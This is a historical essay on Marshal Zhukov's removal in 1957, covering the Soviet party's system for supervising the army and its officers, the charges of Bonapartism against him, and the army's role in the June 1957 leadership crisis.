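# Marshal Zhukov's removal in 1957 and the Soviet party's fear of military Bonapartism

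## Zhukov, the party and its political officers

Georgy Zhukov (1896–1974) was the most celebrated Soviet commander of the Second World War and became the country's minister of defence in February 1955. The Soviet leadership dismissed him on 26 October 1957. Within days the Communist Party also removed him from both its ruling bodies, accusing him of taking the armed forces out of the party's control and building a cult around himself. Leading party figures compared him to Napoleon Bonaparte. Four months before his dismissal, he had helped the party's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, survive an attempt by colleagues to depose him.

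The party had spent almost forty years devising ways to watch its own officers, and in 1957 its leaders accused Zhukov of dismantling these controls. Whether they were right is uncertain, but the question bears on the wider problem of how political leaders can know what their armed forces are doing, and stop it if necessary, when others give the daily orders. That problem would remain if machines and software took over part of the soldiers' work.

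### The marshal

Zhukov came from a poor peasant family, served in the tsar's cavalry in the First World War and then fought for the Bolsheviks in the civil war. In August 1939 he defeated a Japanese army at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border. He was chief of the General Staff when Germany invaded in June 1941, and over the next two years Stalin sent him to a series of threatened fronts, including Leningrad, Moscow and Stalingrad. In 1945 his troops took Berlin, where he accepted the German surrender, and he inspected the victory parade on Red Square.

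His first fall followed quickly. General Eisenhower, who saw Zhukov and Stalin together in Moscow in August 1945, thought Zhukov "a great favorite with Stalin", according to the CIA's internal study *Party-Military Relations in the USSR and the Fall of Marshal Zhukov* (1959). Less than a year later Stalin removed him from command of the ground forces and from the party's Central Committee, and sent him to run the Odessa military district and later the Urals district. The usual explanation is that Stalin feared Zhukov's popularity. The émigré historian Boris Nicolaevsky gave a more specific explanation in his November 1957 article *The Fall of Zhukov*, writing that Zhukov had resisted a postwar purge of the army. The two explanations are compatible, but neither the CIA's analysts nor Nicolaevsky had access to the Soviet files.

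Zhukov's return to favor began while Stalin was still alive, and Stalin must have allowed it. Many people later credited Khrushchev, but the dates make that unlikely for at least the first steps. CIA analysts could only guess that Zhukov was back in Moscow by 1950 or 1951, since nobody had announced it. There is firmer evidence of his political recovery from 1952. That spring a leading literary magazine set in type a story by Konstantin Simonov with a flattering portrait of him, and in October the party congress elected him a candidate, or non-voting, member of the Central Committee. Nicolaevsky knew of no other recent case in which the party had expelled a man from the Central Committee and readmitted him within a few years. He suspected that Georgy Malenkov, then one of Stalin's closest deputies, was involved.

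Stalin died in March 1953, and by May Zhukov was first deputy minister of defence. In June the new leaders turned on one of their own, Lavrenty Beria, who ran the police and had troops at his disposal. They needed armed men who did not answer to Beria, and only the army had them. The CIA's *Recent Developments in Political Status of Soviet Armed Forces* (1955) cites one of the agency's informants, who saw tanks in central Moscow on the evening of 26 June and heard the next morning that Beria was under arrest. The informant had heard second-hand that the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, had brought an armoured division into the city to offset Beria's troops. Several people who were there later said that Zhukov was among the officers who walked into the Kremlin meeting and seized Beria. The party leaders were now under an obligation to the army because they had used it to settle a quarrel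 among themselves.

In February 1955 Bulganin replaced Malenkov as premier, and Zhukov succeeded Bulganin as defence minister. Bulganin held a marshal's rank but had made his career as a politician. Zhukov was the first professional soldier to head the combined armed forces since 1949. CIA analysts called him the most popular figure in the country and saw no reason to doubt his loyalty to the party. They also thought the leadership was already building up Marshal Ivan Konev as a counterweight.

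### Who ruled

The Soviet Union had a premier and ministries, but the party decided what they did. Formally the party's highest authority was its congress, which met every few years and elected a Central Committee of senior officials. A full meeting of that committee was called a plenum. Between plenums, a group of about ten men, the Presidium (earlier and later called the Politburo), ruled the country. The First Secretary, who from 1953 was Khrushchev, headed the party's paid staff and had great influence over appointments, including those that carried a seat on the Central Committee. Soldiers had little influence in these bodies. In 1955 eight of the Central Committee's 125 voting members held military rank, and the CIA analysts regarded three of them as politicians in uniform. No career soldier sat in the Presidium, so when Zhukov became defense minister he took orders from a group he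 did not belong to. He became a candidate member in February 1956, and in June 1957 he was the first professional officer to become a full member.

### How the party watched a regiment

Soviet doctrine rejected the idea that an army should stand outside politics. Kletskov, a serving political officer, wrote a thesis on the plenum that condemned Zhukov, *Октябрьский пленум ЦК КПСС 1957 г. и его значение* (1962). In it, he repeated the official view that the idea of an apolitical army was a fraud that capitalists used to keep their soldiers obedient. He traced the party's claim to control the army back to a Central Committee resolution of December 1918 that required the war department to follow the committee's directives and work under its direct control.

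The first instrument of that control was the military commissar, who kept watch on the former tsarist officers whose skills the Bolsheviks needed. In *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (1918), Trotsky called the commissar "the direct political agent of Soviet power within the army". The party phased commissars out as Communist officers rose through the ranks, brought them back in 1937 and withdrew them again in 1940. After the German invasion, it restored them through a Supreme Soviet decree, *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941). It abolished them for good in October 1942, giving each commander a deputy for political affairs instead.

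In a regiment of the mid-1950s, the colonel gave the orders, and his deputy, the political officer, was on paper his subordinate. But the division's political officer had picked the deputy, and the division's political section sent him instructions and read his reports. His promotions came from higher up the same political chain. The colonel was almost certainly a Communist too, since Nicolaevsky put party membership at about 90 per cent of all officers and 100 per cent above the rank of major. The party could therefore discipline him for what he did as a commander. The encyclopedia article *Main Political Directorate* describes this arrangement as a "shadow system of command".

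According to the CIA's *Duties and Responsibilities of Political Officers* (1951), a raw report that the agency marked as unevaluated, a regiment's political officer planned mass political meetings each month and gave at least one lecture himself. He also supervised the organisers of the party and its youth league, the Komsomol, and ran the regiment's club and library. Twice a month he reported in writing on the regiment's morale and political condition. Soldiers attended four hours of political lectures a week, or 208 a year. In a recruit's first year, 100 of those hours went on ideology and political debate, and 16 on discipline.

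The informant behind that report believed that the political officer was really the commander's superior, and could tell him to stop drinking or pay more attention to training. This probably overstates the political officer's authority in 1955. A 1951 directive had confined political officers to political matters because they kept interfering in command. By 1954 there were none below battalion level, and company commanders did the political work themselves. The CIA study of 1959 makes the more modest and more believable claim that the political officer often meddled in the commander's work, especially training, because he had two superiors to satisfy.

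The regiment also had a party organisation, made up of all its Communists whatever their rank. It elected a secretary, but the political officer chose the nominee and directed the organisation's work on propaganda, discipline and the soldiers' welfare. It was weaker than its civilian counterparts. A factory's party organisation could check whether the managers were carrying out the plan, but a regiment's had no right to check how the colonel carried out his orders.

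The evidence conflicts on whether a party cell could criticise its commander. CIA analysts in 1955 had information that it was not allowed to, because criticism might damage discipline. Four years later, CIA analysts could find no such immunity in the party statutes or the army's 1951 service regulations. Perhaps practice had drifted from the rules. Zhukov soon sided with the commanders in a secret order, which his enemies would use heavily against him.

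The next level of supervision was well above the regiment. Armies, fleets and military districts (the big territorial commands) each had a Military Council made up of the commander, a political member and others. According to the CIA report of 1951, the Central Committee had in February of that year restored a post for its own general on the staff of each army. He sat on the Military Council and was nominally second in command, but his real task was to report to the Central Committee on the commanding general and the state of the troops. He was outside the political officers' hierarchy, though he chose the army's chief political officer, and the informant says that commanders feared him. The informant also claimed that this general had unlimited power. No second source confirms the account in the same detail, so it is safer to rely on it for the broad arrangement than for that claim.

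The party also drew senior commanders into its own committees. In early 1954 nine of the eleven district commanders in non-Russian republics with major headquarters joined the local party's ruling bureau. A high-ranking defector told the CIA that Malenkov wanted generals to have party duties because party discipline would then bind them more tightly, even though the appointments looked like a gain for the army.

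The KGB, the state security service, had its own officers among the troops. They ran military counter-intelligence, recruited informers among the soldiers and took orders from neither the unit's commander nor its political officer. Beria's fall had brought the KGB under closer party supervision, but the CIA analysts believed that its network in the army was as active as ever. They also noted that the KGB's chairman and both of the deputies they could identify had previously worked with Khrushchev. The security officers' findings about the army were therefore likely to reach the First Secretary without passing through the Defence Ministry.

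The political officers, by contrast, reported to a body inside the ministry, the Main Political Directorate, headed by Colonel General Aleksei Zheltov, a man of the party apparatus. The Directorate was both a branch of the ministry, which made Zheltov the minister's deputy for political affairs, and a department of the Central Committee, which gave him access to the party leaders over the minister's head. Nobody had needed to settle which authority came first if the two disagreed. According to the CIA study of 1959, no professional soldier had yet stood high enough in the party to press the question. In retrospect, the arrangement was weak because the reports of political officers and the work of the party organisations both passed through an office that a determined minister could treat as part of his staff.

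Scholars disagree about how effective this supervision was. Roman Kolkowicz (1966), in *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party*, treated party and army as rival institutions and argued that the struggle for power after Stalin's death had weakened the party's controls and strengthened the officers. Timothy Colton (1979), in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority*, rejected the premise that the two were natural opponents and that the political officers held the army down. He argued that the party's organs in the army had come to have few of the features needed for effective control. On Kolkowicz's account, Zhukov weakened what kept the army obedient when he cut back the political officers, whereas on Colton's he trimmed a bureaucracy and the army's obedience rested on something else.

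### One-man command

The party had a second principle for its army, which conflicted with the first. Under one-man command (*yedinonachalie*), a single commander gives a unit its orders without needing a political officer's consent. The military argument for it is that troops under fire cannot wait for two people to agree, and that a commander whom others can overrule cannot fairly be blamed for the result. According to the CIA study of 1959, the principle was a staple of Leninist administrative theory and became the Red Army's norm in 1925. From 1928, commanders who were party members also took responsibility for political training. The purges of the late 1930s pushed the principle aside, but calls for it grew louder again from 1942 onwards.

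Formally, one-man command and political supervision were compatible, because the political officer of 1955 could not countermand an order. But he could report on the commander afterwards. Suppose that a colonel cancels a political lecture to give his gunners another morning on the range, and they still shoot badly. The political officer may then write to the division that the colonel neglects political education and has poor results to show for it. A security officer may have heard something too. Next time, the colonel will think about those reports before he gives the order. Because a commander anticipates such reports, supervision can hamper him even if nobody breaks the rule that he alone commands.

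Kolkowicz writes in *The Party's Control System in the Military* that the party's leaders were well aware of the disruption that several sources of authority cause within one unit. The summary of *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966), a paper from the American research institute RAND, describes commanders who were open to criticism from party officials, their political assistants and subordinates of every rank, and who were kept uncertain about their own standing. According to the summary, the leaders accepted the damage to morale and efficiency in exchange for detailed control.

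Before Zhukov became minister, the army was already arguing over how far party work should give way to military needs. In January 1955, a month before his appointment, the army newspaper *Red Star* printed an article titled "Party Work Should Be Subordinated to the Interests of the Unit's Battle-Readiness". Nicolaevsky saw the whole history of the Soviet army as a struggle between the military command and the Political Directorate, and he counted Zhukov among the men behind the reform of 1940, which had put political workers under the commanders. On that reading, Zhukov's aims as minister were neither new nor peculiar to him, but a minister with his fame and, eventually, a seat in the Presidium was new.

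### Where the word Bonapartism came from

After ten years of revolution, many people in France respected the army but few respected the republic's politicians. In November 1799 Napoleon Bonaparte, a thirty-year-old general who had won a string of victories, used troops to disperse the legislature and made himself head of the government, and five years later he became emperor.

Karl Marx gave Bonapartism its theoretical meaning in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), which is about Napoleon's nephew. Louis Bonaparte was not a great soldier. Voters had elected him president after the revolution of 1848, and in December 1851 he overthrew the constitution with the army's help. Marx argued that the propertied classes were by then more afraid of the workers than of a dictator, and gave up political power to keep their property. The peasants, scattered over millions of smallholdings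 and unable to organise, voted for a famous name. In Marx's account, no class could rule alone, so the officials and the army could rise above them all under one man.

Russian Marxists combined Napoleon I and his nephew Napoleon III in their idea of Bonapartism. They used the word to mean that a popular soldier captures the state a revolution has made and rules above parties and classes. They knew the French Revolution well and looked for parallels to its later stages in their own, so they made the accusation readily. Lenin made it in 1917 against Alexander Kerensky, the head of the Provisional Government, and the Menshevik leader Julius Martov made it against Lenin. The word was already being used loosely, since neither Kerensky nor Lenin was a soldier.

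Leon Trotsky fitted the comparison with Bonaparte better. He had built the Red Army, he was still its political chief, and after Lenin he was the best-known man in the country. When Lenin fell mortally ill, the three Politburo members who meant to succeed him, Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev and Stalin, joined forces against Trotsky. Their public campaign began on 15 December 1923 with an article by Stalin in *Pravda* that charged him with indiscipline. Cliff's *The campaign against Trotsky* recounts that they accused him of breaking the Politburo's unanimity. The comparison with Bonaparte also circulated. Trotsky took it seriously, and later explained that he had held back from exposing his rivals partly because people might see him as another Bonaparte. In January 1924 the leadership replaced the head of the army's political directorate, Vladimir Antonov-Ovseenko, who had sided with Trotsky.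 A year later Trotsky gave up the war commissariat without moving any troops. In exile he accused Stalin of Bonapartism.

The next marshal to be seen as a potential Bonaparte was Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's most gifted military theorist. Émigré newspapers had long called him a Russian Bonaparte. On 11 June 1937 a military court secretly tried him and seven other senior commanders for treason and conspiracy to seize power. Interrogators had tortured the defendants into false confessions. All eight were shot within hours, and a purge of thousands of officers followed. Soviet judges annulled the verdict in January 1957, when Zhukov, who had supported Tukhachevsky's rehabilitation, was minister of defence. Only nine months after the court threw out this case, the most famous of its kind, there was again talk in the Kremlin of a marshal with designs on power.

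## What Zhukov changed in political supervision

Zhukov changed the party's supervision of the army piecemeal over about two and a half years, mostly through routine means such as class timetables and ministry orders. Others had pushed in the same direction before him. According to the CIA study of 1959, Marshal Vasilevsky, war minister in Stalin's last years, praised the commanders at the party congress of October 1952 and did not mention the political officers. The military press recorded much of what Zhukov did openly. The main witnesses to his secret measures are the people who condemned him in October 1957, and they wanted to show those measures in the worst light.

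### The political classes

Zhukov's ministry kept the soldiers' weekly political classes but changed their content and their teachers. On 13 October 1955 the army newspaper *Red Star* announced that political studies would include many more topics from military education. Each platoon leader would now teach his own men and be responsible for both their political education and their military training. During 1956 the press promoted a "unified process", in which soldiers learned discipline, military courtesy and the traditions of the service alongside purely military subjects. Soldiers spent fewer hours on Marxism-Leninism, political economy and party history.

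Zhukov said he made the changes because the existing political work did nothing for training or discipline and did not help soldiers master new weapons. The CIA analysts believed him, and pointed to articles that fit badly with the later charge that he wanted to stamp out party influence. In September 1955 *Red Star* called for compulsory sessions on current politics at least three times a week and told units to stop using the time for military training. In November the ministry's radio station for the troops in Germany complained that political workers prepared badly and hardly ever lectured on party history or Soviet policy. Although the ministry soon reduced the time for party history, this complaint suggests that in 1955 nobody there planned to drop the subject.

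The change in who taught political classes probably mattered more than the change in syllabus. Companies had already lost their political officers by 1954, and the new rule moved still more of the party's teaching into the ordinary chain of command. The classes carried the party's message down to the soldiers but brought little information back up, so the Central Committee learned almost nothing from platoon leaders' lessons about whether their colonel was competent or loyal.

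### Zhukov's speeches of 1956

Party meetings were a better source of such news because members could complain there. In January 1956 Zhukov told a party conference of the Moscow Military District that some people in the district had tried to use party meetings to criticise how commanders performed their service duties. He said such attempts deserved condemnation, and that the task was to strengthen commanders' authority and support officers who demanded a lot of their men.

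The phrase "service duties" (*sluzhebnaya deyatelnost*) is broad enough to cover training, discipline, the state of the barracks and the food. If a party meeting may not discuss these, it can still discuss an officer's drinking or his neglect of party work, but not whether he does his job well.

In March, Zhukov and Aleksei Zheltov, the head of the Main Political Directorate, signed a directive on how the troops should study the recent party congress. The study was meant to strengthen one-man command and discipline and help soldiers master their equipment, so Zheltov had at least put his name to the minister's priorities. That month the ministry also made commanders personally responsible for the military training of their political officers and required each major headquarters to report on progress. The argument was that political officers who did not understand their unit's weapons could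 not help anyone use them. The requirement made political officers answer for part of their work to the commanders they were supposed to watch, but the party kept it after Zhukov had gone.

In April Zhukov attacked the Directorate at a conference of political workers from all the armed forces. He began by complaining that it had not called its leading officials together for seven years. He told the political workers to stop judging units from paperwork and directing them from offices, and to go to the units, see the commanders for themselves and replace those who were unsuitable. He said their propaganda had little to do with the troops' practical problems, and he blamed poor political training for "intolerable laxities" in discipline. He also wanted the political bodies to support commanders and protect the standing of everyone in command, down to the non-commissioned officers.

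He then asked for a major study of how these bodies were organised and staffed. He thought that they had too many posts, and that the party and Komsomol organisations could do some of the work with more imagination. Although the proposal appeared to give ordinary Communists a larger role, the CIA analysts pointed out that it would move work from political officers, who could question a commander's decisions, to unit party organisations, which could not. They thought it would ultimately have made the Directorate answer to the ministry alone.

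### Order No. 0090 and its Stalinist precedent

On 12 May 1956 Zhukov turned the position in his January speech into a rule with Order No. 0090, which forbade party meetings to criticise commanders' service activity. The order essentially repeated and developed Order No. 0085 of 30 April 1951, issued on Stalin's instructions, according to Bregeda (2012), *Ставлення українського населення до усунення Г. Жукова від влади*, an archival study of how people in Ukraine received Zhukov's fall. The 1951 order was thus a close precedent for a position that the CIA study, which relied on the speech, described as "for practical purposes, without precedent".

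Soviet ministries put zeros in front of the numbers of secret orders, so Order 0085 would not have appeared in the party statutes or service regulations, where the American analysts had looked. The order probably also explains why the CIA had heard in 1955 that party cells could not criticise their commanders. The CIA study guessed that Zhukov had issued a secret ban on such criticism soon after taking office, because commanders had cited one at least twice to silence critics, but they may have been citing an earlier ban by Stalin.

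The precedent makes it harder to present Zhukov as a reformer who was freeing the army from Stalin's system. Three weeks after the dismissal, the historian Isaac Deutscher published a magazine article, *Did Zhukov Carry De-Stalinisation Too Far?* (1957), which described great opposition among the officers to a return to Stalinist methods of party control. He may well have been right about their mood, but Zhukov had renewed one of Stalin's rules on criticism of commanders. According to Bregeda, Zhukov admitted at the October plenum that he had to some extent repeated Stalin's style of work.

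Still, the two orders differed in political meaning. Stalin headed the party, so a rule he wanted had its authority. He was also strengthening other forms of supervision at the time, if the CIA's informant was right about the Central Committee's generals. Zhukov's accusers said that he issued Order 0090 without telling the Central Committee, and so took over its right to regulate party organisations. The timing made matters worse, because Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's rule at the party congress three months earlier and the party was supposed to be reviving open discussion among its members.

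Kletskov, the political officer who wrote a thesis on the plenum, gives the best account of how the ban worked in practice. When the secretaries of the navy's party organisations met in Moscow in January 1957, many complained that their members could no longer criticise anything that mattered. Komarov, the head of the navy's Political Administration, replied that criticising officers' service activity would do no good while the party was strengthening one-man command. If a ship was badly prepared and a Communist officer was to blame, members could criticise the party bureau instead. A sailor could also point out failings in his section without naming the officer in charge or discussing his orders. Komarov said the officer would be in the room and would surely understand that the criticism was meant for him.

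The arrangement left little room for criticism because most party members in the forces were officers. Kletskov says many party organisations had only one or two ordinary sailors, who were the only people members could criticise sharply by name. Meetings also had no right to order an officer to correct problems. In one regiment of the Transbaikal district, members complained that the barracks had no light and the men had nothing to do in the evenings. The commander called this interference in his official duties and walked out.

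Kletskov was hostile to Zhukov and accused him of following a Bonapartist course, so his general statements are somewhat less reliable. The Komarov episode is better evidence because Kletskov took it from a printed collection of the meeting's papers. Komarov, a senior political officer, defended the ban as party policy, so at least part of the political apparatus was enforcing it.

### Staff, letters to Moscow and the councils

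The plenum's other charges are harder to date. One is that Zhukov cut the political bodies in the army and fleet. He had certainly called them overstaffed, but the list of charges in Bregeda gives no number of posts, so it is hard to say how far the cuts weakened supervision. The armed forces as a whole were shrinking. Abramova (2011), in *Незавершенная реформа Н.С. Хрущёва*, cites a secret memorandum from Zhukov and his chief of staff that put the forces' strength at 5,396,038 on 1 March 1953 and 4,406,216 on 1 January 1956. The army shrank by another 420,000 people during 1956, almost a tenth of the total. Disbanding a regiment also eliminates its political officer's post, so the charge is serious only if the political staff shrank faster than the units they supervised. That is quite possible after the April speech, but the accusers did not show it.

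A second group of charges concerns direct contact with the Central Committee. Party statutes gave every member the right to take a question to any party body, up to the Central Committee, and the Main Political Directorate had its own access to the party leaders. The accusers said that Zhukov had forbidden Communists in the forces to appeal to the committee and the Directorate to inform it about the state of the troops.

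These are the most damaging and least documented charges about supervision. They come without an order number, a date or Zhukov's side. Kletskov, who had no wish to play the accusation down, describes an atmosphere in which appeals to the Central Committee on any subject were practically forbidden. That is a weaker claim than a written ban. The effect could have been much the same, because an officer who believes a letter to Moscow will end his career does not need an order to stop him writing it. But a general climate of fear is harder to attribute to one man's decision.

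The councils at the top of the army had lapsed as well. Soviet doctrine required collective discussion of the most important questions even under one-man command, and in the forces this was the job of the Military Councils. Zhukov's accusers said he had restricted these councils in the districts and fleets and had moved to abolish the Higher Military Council above them. Marshal Vasily Chuikov, who commanded the Kiev district, told a meeting after the plenum that his council sent all its decisions to the ministry, sometimes with specific questions, but that nobody read them or replied.

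Bregeda records that Chuikov also said the Main Military Council had not met once under Bulganin or Zhukov. The list of charges uses a different name and may refer to a different body. If Chuikov was right about the dates, the council had already stopped meeting when Zhukov took over. In that case Bulganin was the first to blame, though Zhukov did nothing to revive it.

### The Instructions of April 1957

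By early 1957 the party statutes and the minister's order conflicted over what a party meeting could discuss. On 27 April the Central Committee issued new Instructions calling on party organisations in the army and navy to do more to rally the forces around the party and the government. The Instructions also barred party meetings from criticising "the orders and commands of commanders".

Zhukov seemed at first to have won. The CIA analysts guessed that he had probably asked for the document himself, to get his position in writing, and that Khrushchev may have agreed to it to settle the dispute between Zhukov and the Directorate. They found no evidence from the spring or early summer that the ministry or the Central Committee saw the text as anything but a confirmation of Zhukov's policy.

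But "orders and commands" is much narrower than "service duties". Suppose a colonel orders a night march in January and half of his lorries break down on the road. Under Order 0090 the regiment's Communists cannot discuss any of this, because both the march and the lorries are part of the colonel's service duties. If only his orders are exempt, they still may not say he was wrong to order the march, but they may ask why nobody had serviced the lorries, whether the drivers had practised in the dark, and what the colonel had done about either. Such questions can do a commander a good deal of harm without challenging his orders.

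The narrow reading appeared in the press soon after the failed attempt to depose Khrushchev in June 1957. Articles began to stress that all Communists had equal rights and responsibilities whatever their rank, and the military papers said that commanders should invite criticism of their professional failings as well as their personal ones. On 12 September *Red Star* carried an article by General Shmelev, the head of political work in the Far Eastern district, praising a meeting that had sharply criticised a commander named Silantev. His offences included calling subordinates out of a party meeting for no good reason. This was presumably an order, so criticising it arguably went beyond even the narrow reading. In the days before Zhukov's dismissal, party publications stated that only formal orders, written or spoken, were exempt from criticism.

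After the plenum, officials claimed that the Central Committee had always intended the Instructions to remedy the harm Zhukov had done. A speaker in Moscow said that until they appeared, party organisations had lacked the rights that the statutes gave them. Given how people had received the text in the spring, this account looks like a later invention, but it may be partly true. The document contained from the start the words that the party later used against Zhukov, and whoever drafted it chose a narrower exemption than the one in his order. The Central Committee had also settled by its own authority a matter that the minister had settled by his, which was useful to it even if he liked the decision at the time.

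### The quarrel with Zheltov

Zhukov's disagreements with the Directorate were also a quarrel with Zheltov, much of it in public. According to the CIA study, he publicly reprimanded Zheltov twice in eleven months. He attacked him in April 1956 and rebuked him again in March 1957, this time before a largely military audience, for taking too long to call a conference of outstanding servicemen. Zheltov had long-standing personal ties to many Presidium members, and a minister who wanted to avoid conflict would have complained to him in private.

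The events of the summer are less certain. The CIA analysts relied on two versions, picked up by two Western correspondents. In one, Zhukov and Zheltov clashed in August over how to explain the June events to the troops. Zhukov accused his deputy of insubordination, Zheltov complained to Khrushchev, and Khrushchev asked Mikhail Suslov, a secretary of the Central Committee, to look into it. Zhukov told Suslov to keep out of defence matters. In the other version, Zhukov did not want the party's letter about the June events read to the occupation troops, because he feared for their morale and discipline. A senior subordinate, presumably Zheltov, had it read anyway. Zhukov dismissed him, and a complaint went to Suslov.

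If the subordinate was Zheltov, he cannot have been dismissed, because he still held his post when Zhukov fell. In both stories, the dispute was about political work among the troops and reached Suslov. In late October, when he was already making the case against Zhukov, Khrushchev gave some support to this general picture by telling party meetings in the Moscow district that Zhukov had tried to remove Zheltov and had schemed to stop his election as a candidate member of the Central Committee.

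Not everyone in the political apparatus took Zheltov's side. Ryabtsev, who headed the political section of an air force school, told a meeting that he could not remember such a "toothless" Directorate in twenty years of party work in the army, and that he could hear neither its voice nor its breathing. Bregeda treats this as a sign that officers did not hold the minister solely responsible for the state of party work. Ryabtsev may have been describing a Directorate that Zhukov had silenced, but his words also fit Zhukov's complaint that it was badly run.

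### Efficiency or independence

There is a good case that Zhukov wanted a more efficient army and little else. He said so repeatedly, in front of the officials whose work he was criticising, and most of his changes had precedents. Nicolaevsky pointed out that the reform of 1940 had already called for "a strict and firm single leadership". There was also less reason to watch commanders, because commissars had guarded against disloyal tsarist officers and by 1957 nearly every senior officer was a Communist. In private most commanders seem to have agreed with Zhukov, even while party meetings were condemning him. A company commander named Gorin called the political officer "an empty space" and said that "Zhukov did the right thing".

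Zhukov was just as impatient with the officers he favoured. A typical punishment for a serious failure in a unit was to remove the commander, demote him and discharge him, all at once. A colonel in the Carpathian district, quoted by Bregeda, said that Zhukov sometimes took away the man's pension as well, and that he punished a whole chain of superiors for one subordinate's offence. This fits a man obsessed with discipline better than one courting the officer corps. Punishing superiors in this way also gave commanders a strong reason to hide their subordinates' offences, and under Order 0090 their party organisations could not bring them up either.

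The case that Zhukov wanted independence rests on the measures that efficiency does not explain. Efficiency could explain limits on political lectures, which take soldiers away from training, and on criticism at meetings, which may undermine a commander. It does not explain blocking the Directorate's confidential reports to the Central Committee. If Zhukov stopped such reports, or frightened officers out of writing to Moscow, he was deciding what the party leaders could know about his ministry. Suslov told the plenum that Zhukov treated the armed forces as his private estate. The plenum linked this to his claims on the border and internal troops and to a secret training school, which raise the separate question of whether he wanted power outside the army.

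The CIA study took a position between the two. Its analysts thought that Zhukov accepted the party's authority over the army but objected to how the party exercised it. He assumed that a minister could run every part of his ministry, including the Directorate, and he pressed this harder after June 1957. He was therefore seeking more political power than the party would allow anyone who also commanded the army. This is probably the best reading of his motives, though the analysts knew little about the alleged limits on reports and appeals. If those charges are true, he wanted to avoid scrutiny as well as interference.

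Whatever Zhukov's motives were, the party leaders cared about how many reporting lines they had left. A reporting line is any route by which news of what the army is doing reaches the political leadership. There is no sign in the charges that Zhukov interfered with the KGB's network among the troops, and the party organisations could probably say more in September 1957 than Order 0085 had allowed in 1955. But the political officers' channel and the councils had weakened, which made the leaders more dependent on the minister's own account. The table gives the most likely state of each line, though the entries for appeals and for the Directorate's reports rest largely on the accusers' word.

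| Reporting line to the Central Committee | 1955 | September 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's own reports | Open | Open, and more important because Zhukov now sat in the Presidium |
| Political officers' reports, through the Main Political Directorate | Open | Weakened by staff cuts and, the accusers said, by a ban on informing the Central Committee; Zheltov could apparently still reach Khrushchev |
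| Criticism at party meetings, passed up by political officers | Weak, if units still applied Order 0085 | Weak but recovering: orders exempt, their results open to criticism |
| Appeals by individual Communists | Open under the party statutes | Weakened, perhaps shut in practice |
| Military Councils of districts and fleets | Open | Weakened: fewer functions, and a ministry that ignored their questions |
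| Main Military Council | Already shut in practice, according to Chuikov | Shut |
| KGB officers among the troops | Open, outside the ministry | Open |
| Commanders' seats on local party committees | Open | Probably open; the charges do not mention them |

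## How the army helped decide the leadership fight of June 1957

In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev as First Secretary. After four days of argument they had to let the Central Committee decide, and at a plenum from 22 to 29 June it expelled the leaders of the attempt. No troops moved, but both sides behaved as though a great deal depended on Zhukov, who did not yet have a vote in the Presidium.

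Nobody took minutes in the Presidium between 18 and 21 June, so historians rely mostly on what those present told the plenum afterwards. Speakers and party officials then edited the plenum transcript. Brown (2025), in *'She Saved Him'*, compares the printed text with the stenographers' original and cites a count showing that editors removed more than three dozen of Zhukov's remarks and about eighteen references to him. Other changes favoured him. Abramova (2013), in *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR*, found that Mikhail Suslov's opening report had left Zhukov out of the list of Khrushchev's supporters, and that someone added his name later. Some edits may date from July, when Zhukov was a hero, and others from after his fall, which would explain the contradiction, but this is a guess.

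### The majority against Khrushchev

Khrushchev's main opponents were Georgy Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich. All three had been close to Stalin and had lost important posts as Khrushchev rose. They disliked his denunciation of Stalin in 1956 and, more recently, his plan to abolish most of the central industrial ministries and set up 107 regional economic councils. The plan, described in Siegelbaum's *The Anti-Party Group*, became law in May 1957 and threatened the Moscow managers who were the three men's strongest supporters.

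They also feared what he might reveal about their part in Stalin's purges. *Khrushchev and the "Anti-Party Group"* (Bohlen, 1962), a reconstruction written for the CIA, repeats Khrushchev's story of the Presidium meeting that approved the rehabilitation of Marshal Tukhachevsky and other officers. In that story, Khrushchev asked the three whether they were sincere now or had been sincere when they agreed to the executions.

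Seven of the Presidium's eleven full members turned against Khrushchev. On Tuesday 18 June two of his allies were out of Moscow, and the count was six to two against him, with only the deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan on his side. His opponents had asked for a meeting about the speeches for Leningrad's 250th anniversary. Once it began, Malenkov proposed that they discuss Khrushchev's conduct instead, with the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, in the chair.

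Khrushchev could refuse to accept a vote against him by arguing that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could remove him. His opponents would then need someone to enforce their decision, or at least to stop others resisting it. According to Abramova, they had little choice of ally. The interior minister was a Khrushchev appointee who had helped investigate Malenkov's part in the repressions. They trusted the KGB's chairman, Ivan Serov, even less and planned to dismiss him. That left the army, which had already proved useful in arresting Beria.

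### Zhukov's choice

Khrushchev's opponents flattered Zhukov by telling him it was time he became a full member of the Presidium. They seem to have waited until the day of the first session to ask whether he supported removing Khrushchev. Abramova suspects they doubted him, with good reason. He had led a commission on the rehabilitation of former prisoners of war, and in 1956 he had drafted an undelivered speech against comrades who thought it unwise to look further into the cult of Stalin.

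Zhukov agreed with them that Serov, the KGB chairman, should be dismissed. Maksim Saburov, a Presidium member, told the plenum that when talk had turned to Serov's informing on people, Zhukov had said he would finish Serov off in no time and leave nothing of the Lubyanka, the KGB's headquarters. When another speaker could not remember who had proposed dismissing Serov, Zhukov called out that he had. Someone later struck this remark from the transcript and pencilled a note that it was inaccurate. Zhukov's wish to remove Serov was significant because the KGB's officers in the army did not report through the Defence Ministry, which Zhukov headed.

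Khrushchev told the plenum that he and his allies had always known of Zhukov's contacts with Molotov, Malenkov and the others, and had used the contacts to find out what the other side was thinking. This may be true, but Khrushchev also needed a harmless explanation because Zhukov had just saved him. Other speakers said that the opponents had been sounding Zhukov out and that he had rebuffed them.

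On the afternoon of 18 June Zhukov was at exercises near Solnechnogorsk, about 65 kilometres from the Kremlin. Leonid Brezhnev, then a junior member of the leadership, told the plenum that Bulganin had let Zhukov go there to keep him out of the meeting, but editors cut that passage. The transcript has conflicting accounts of who called Zhukov back. In some it was Brezhnev and the Moscow party chief, Ekaterina Furtseva, and in others it was Malenkov and his ally Dmitri Shepilov. If Malenkov did call him, the plotters can hardly all have wanted him away.

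Brown gives the best evidence for how Khrushchev's side reacted. In the unedited text, Brezhnev recalled asking what they should do and Furtseva answering, "We must get Zhukov." In the printed version, they reach the decision together. Zhukov said he had driven back at 120 kilometres an hour. Brezhnev met him outside the room and asked whose side he was on, because the outcome would depend on it, but editors cut this exchange too.

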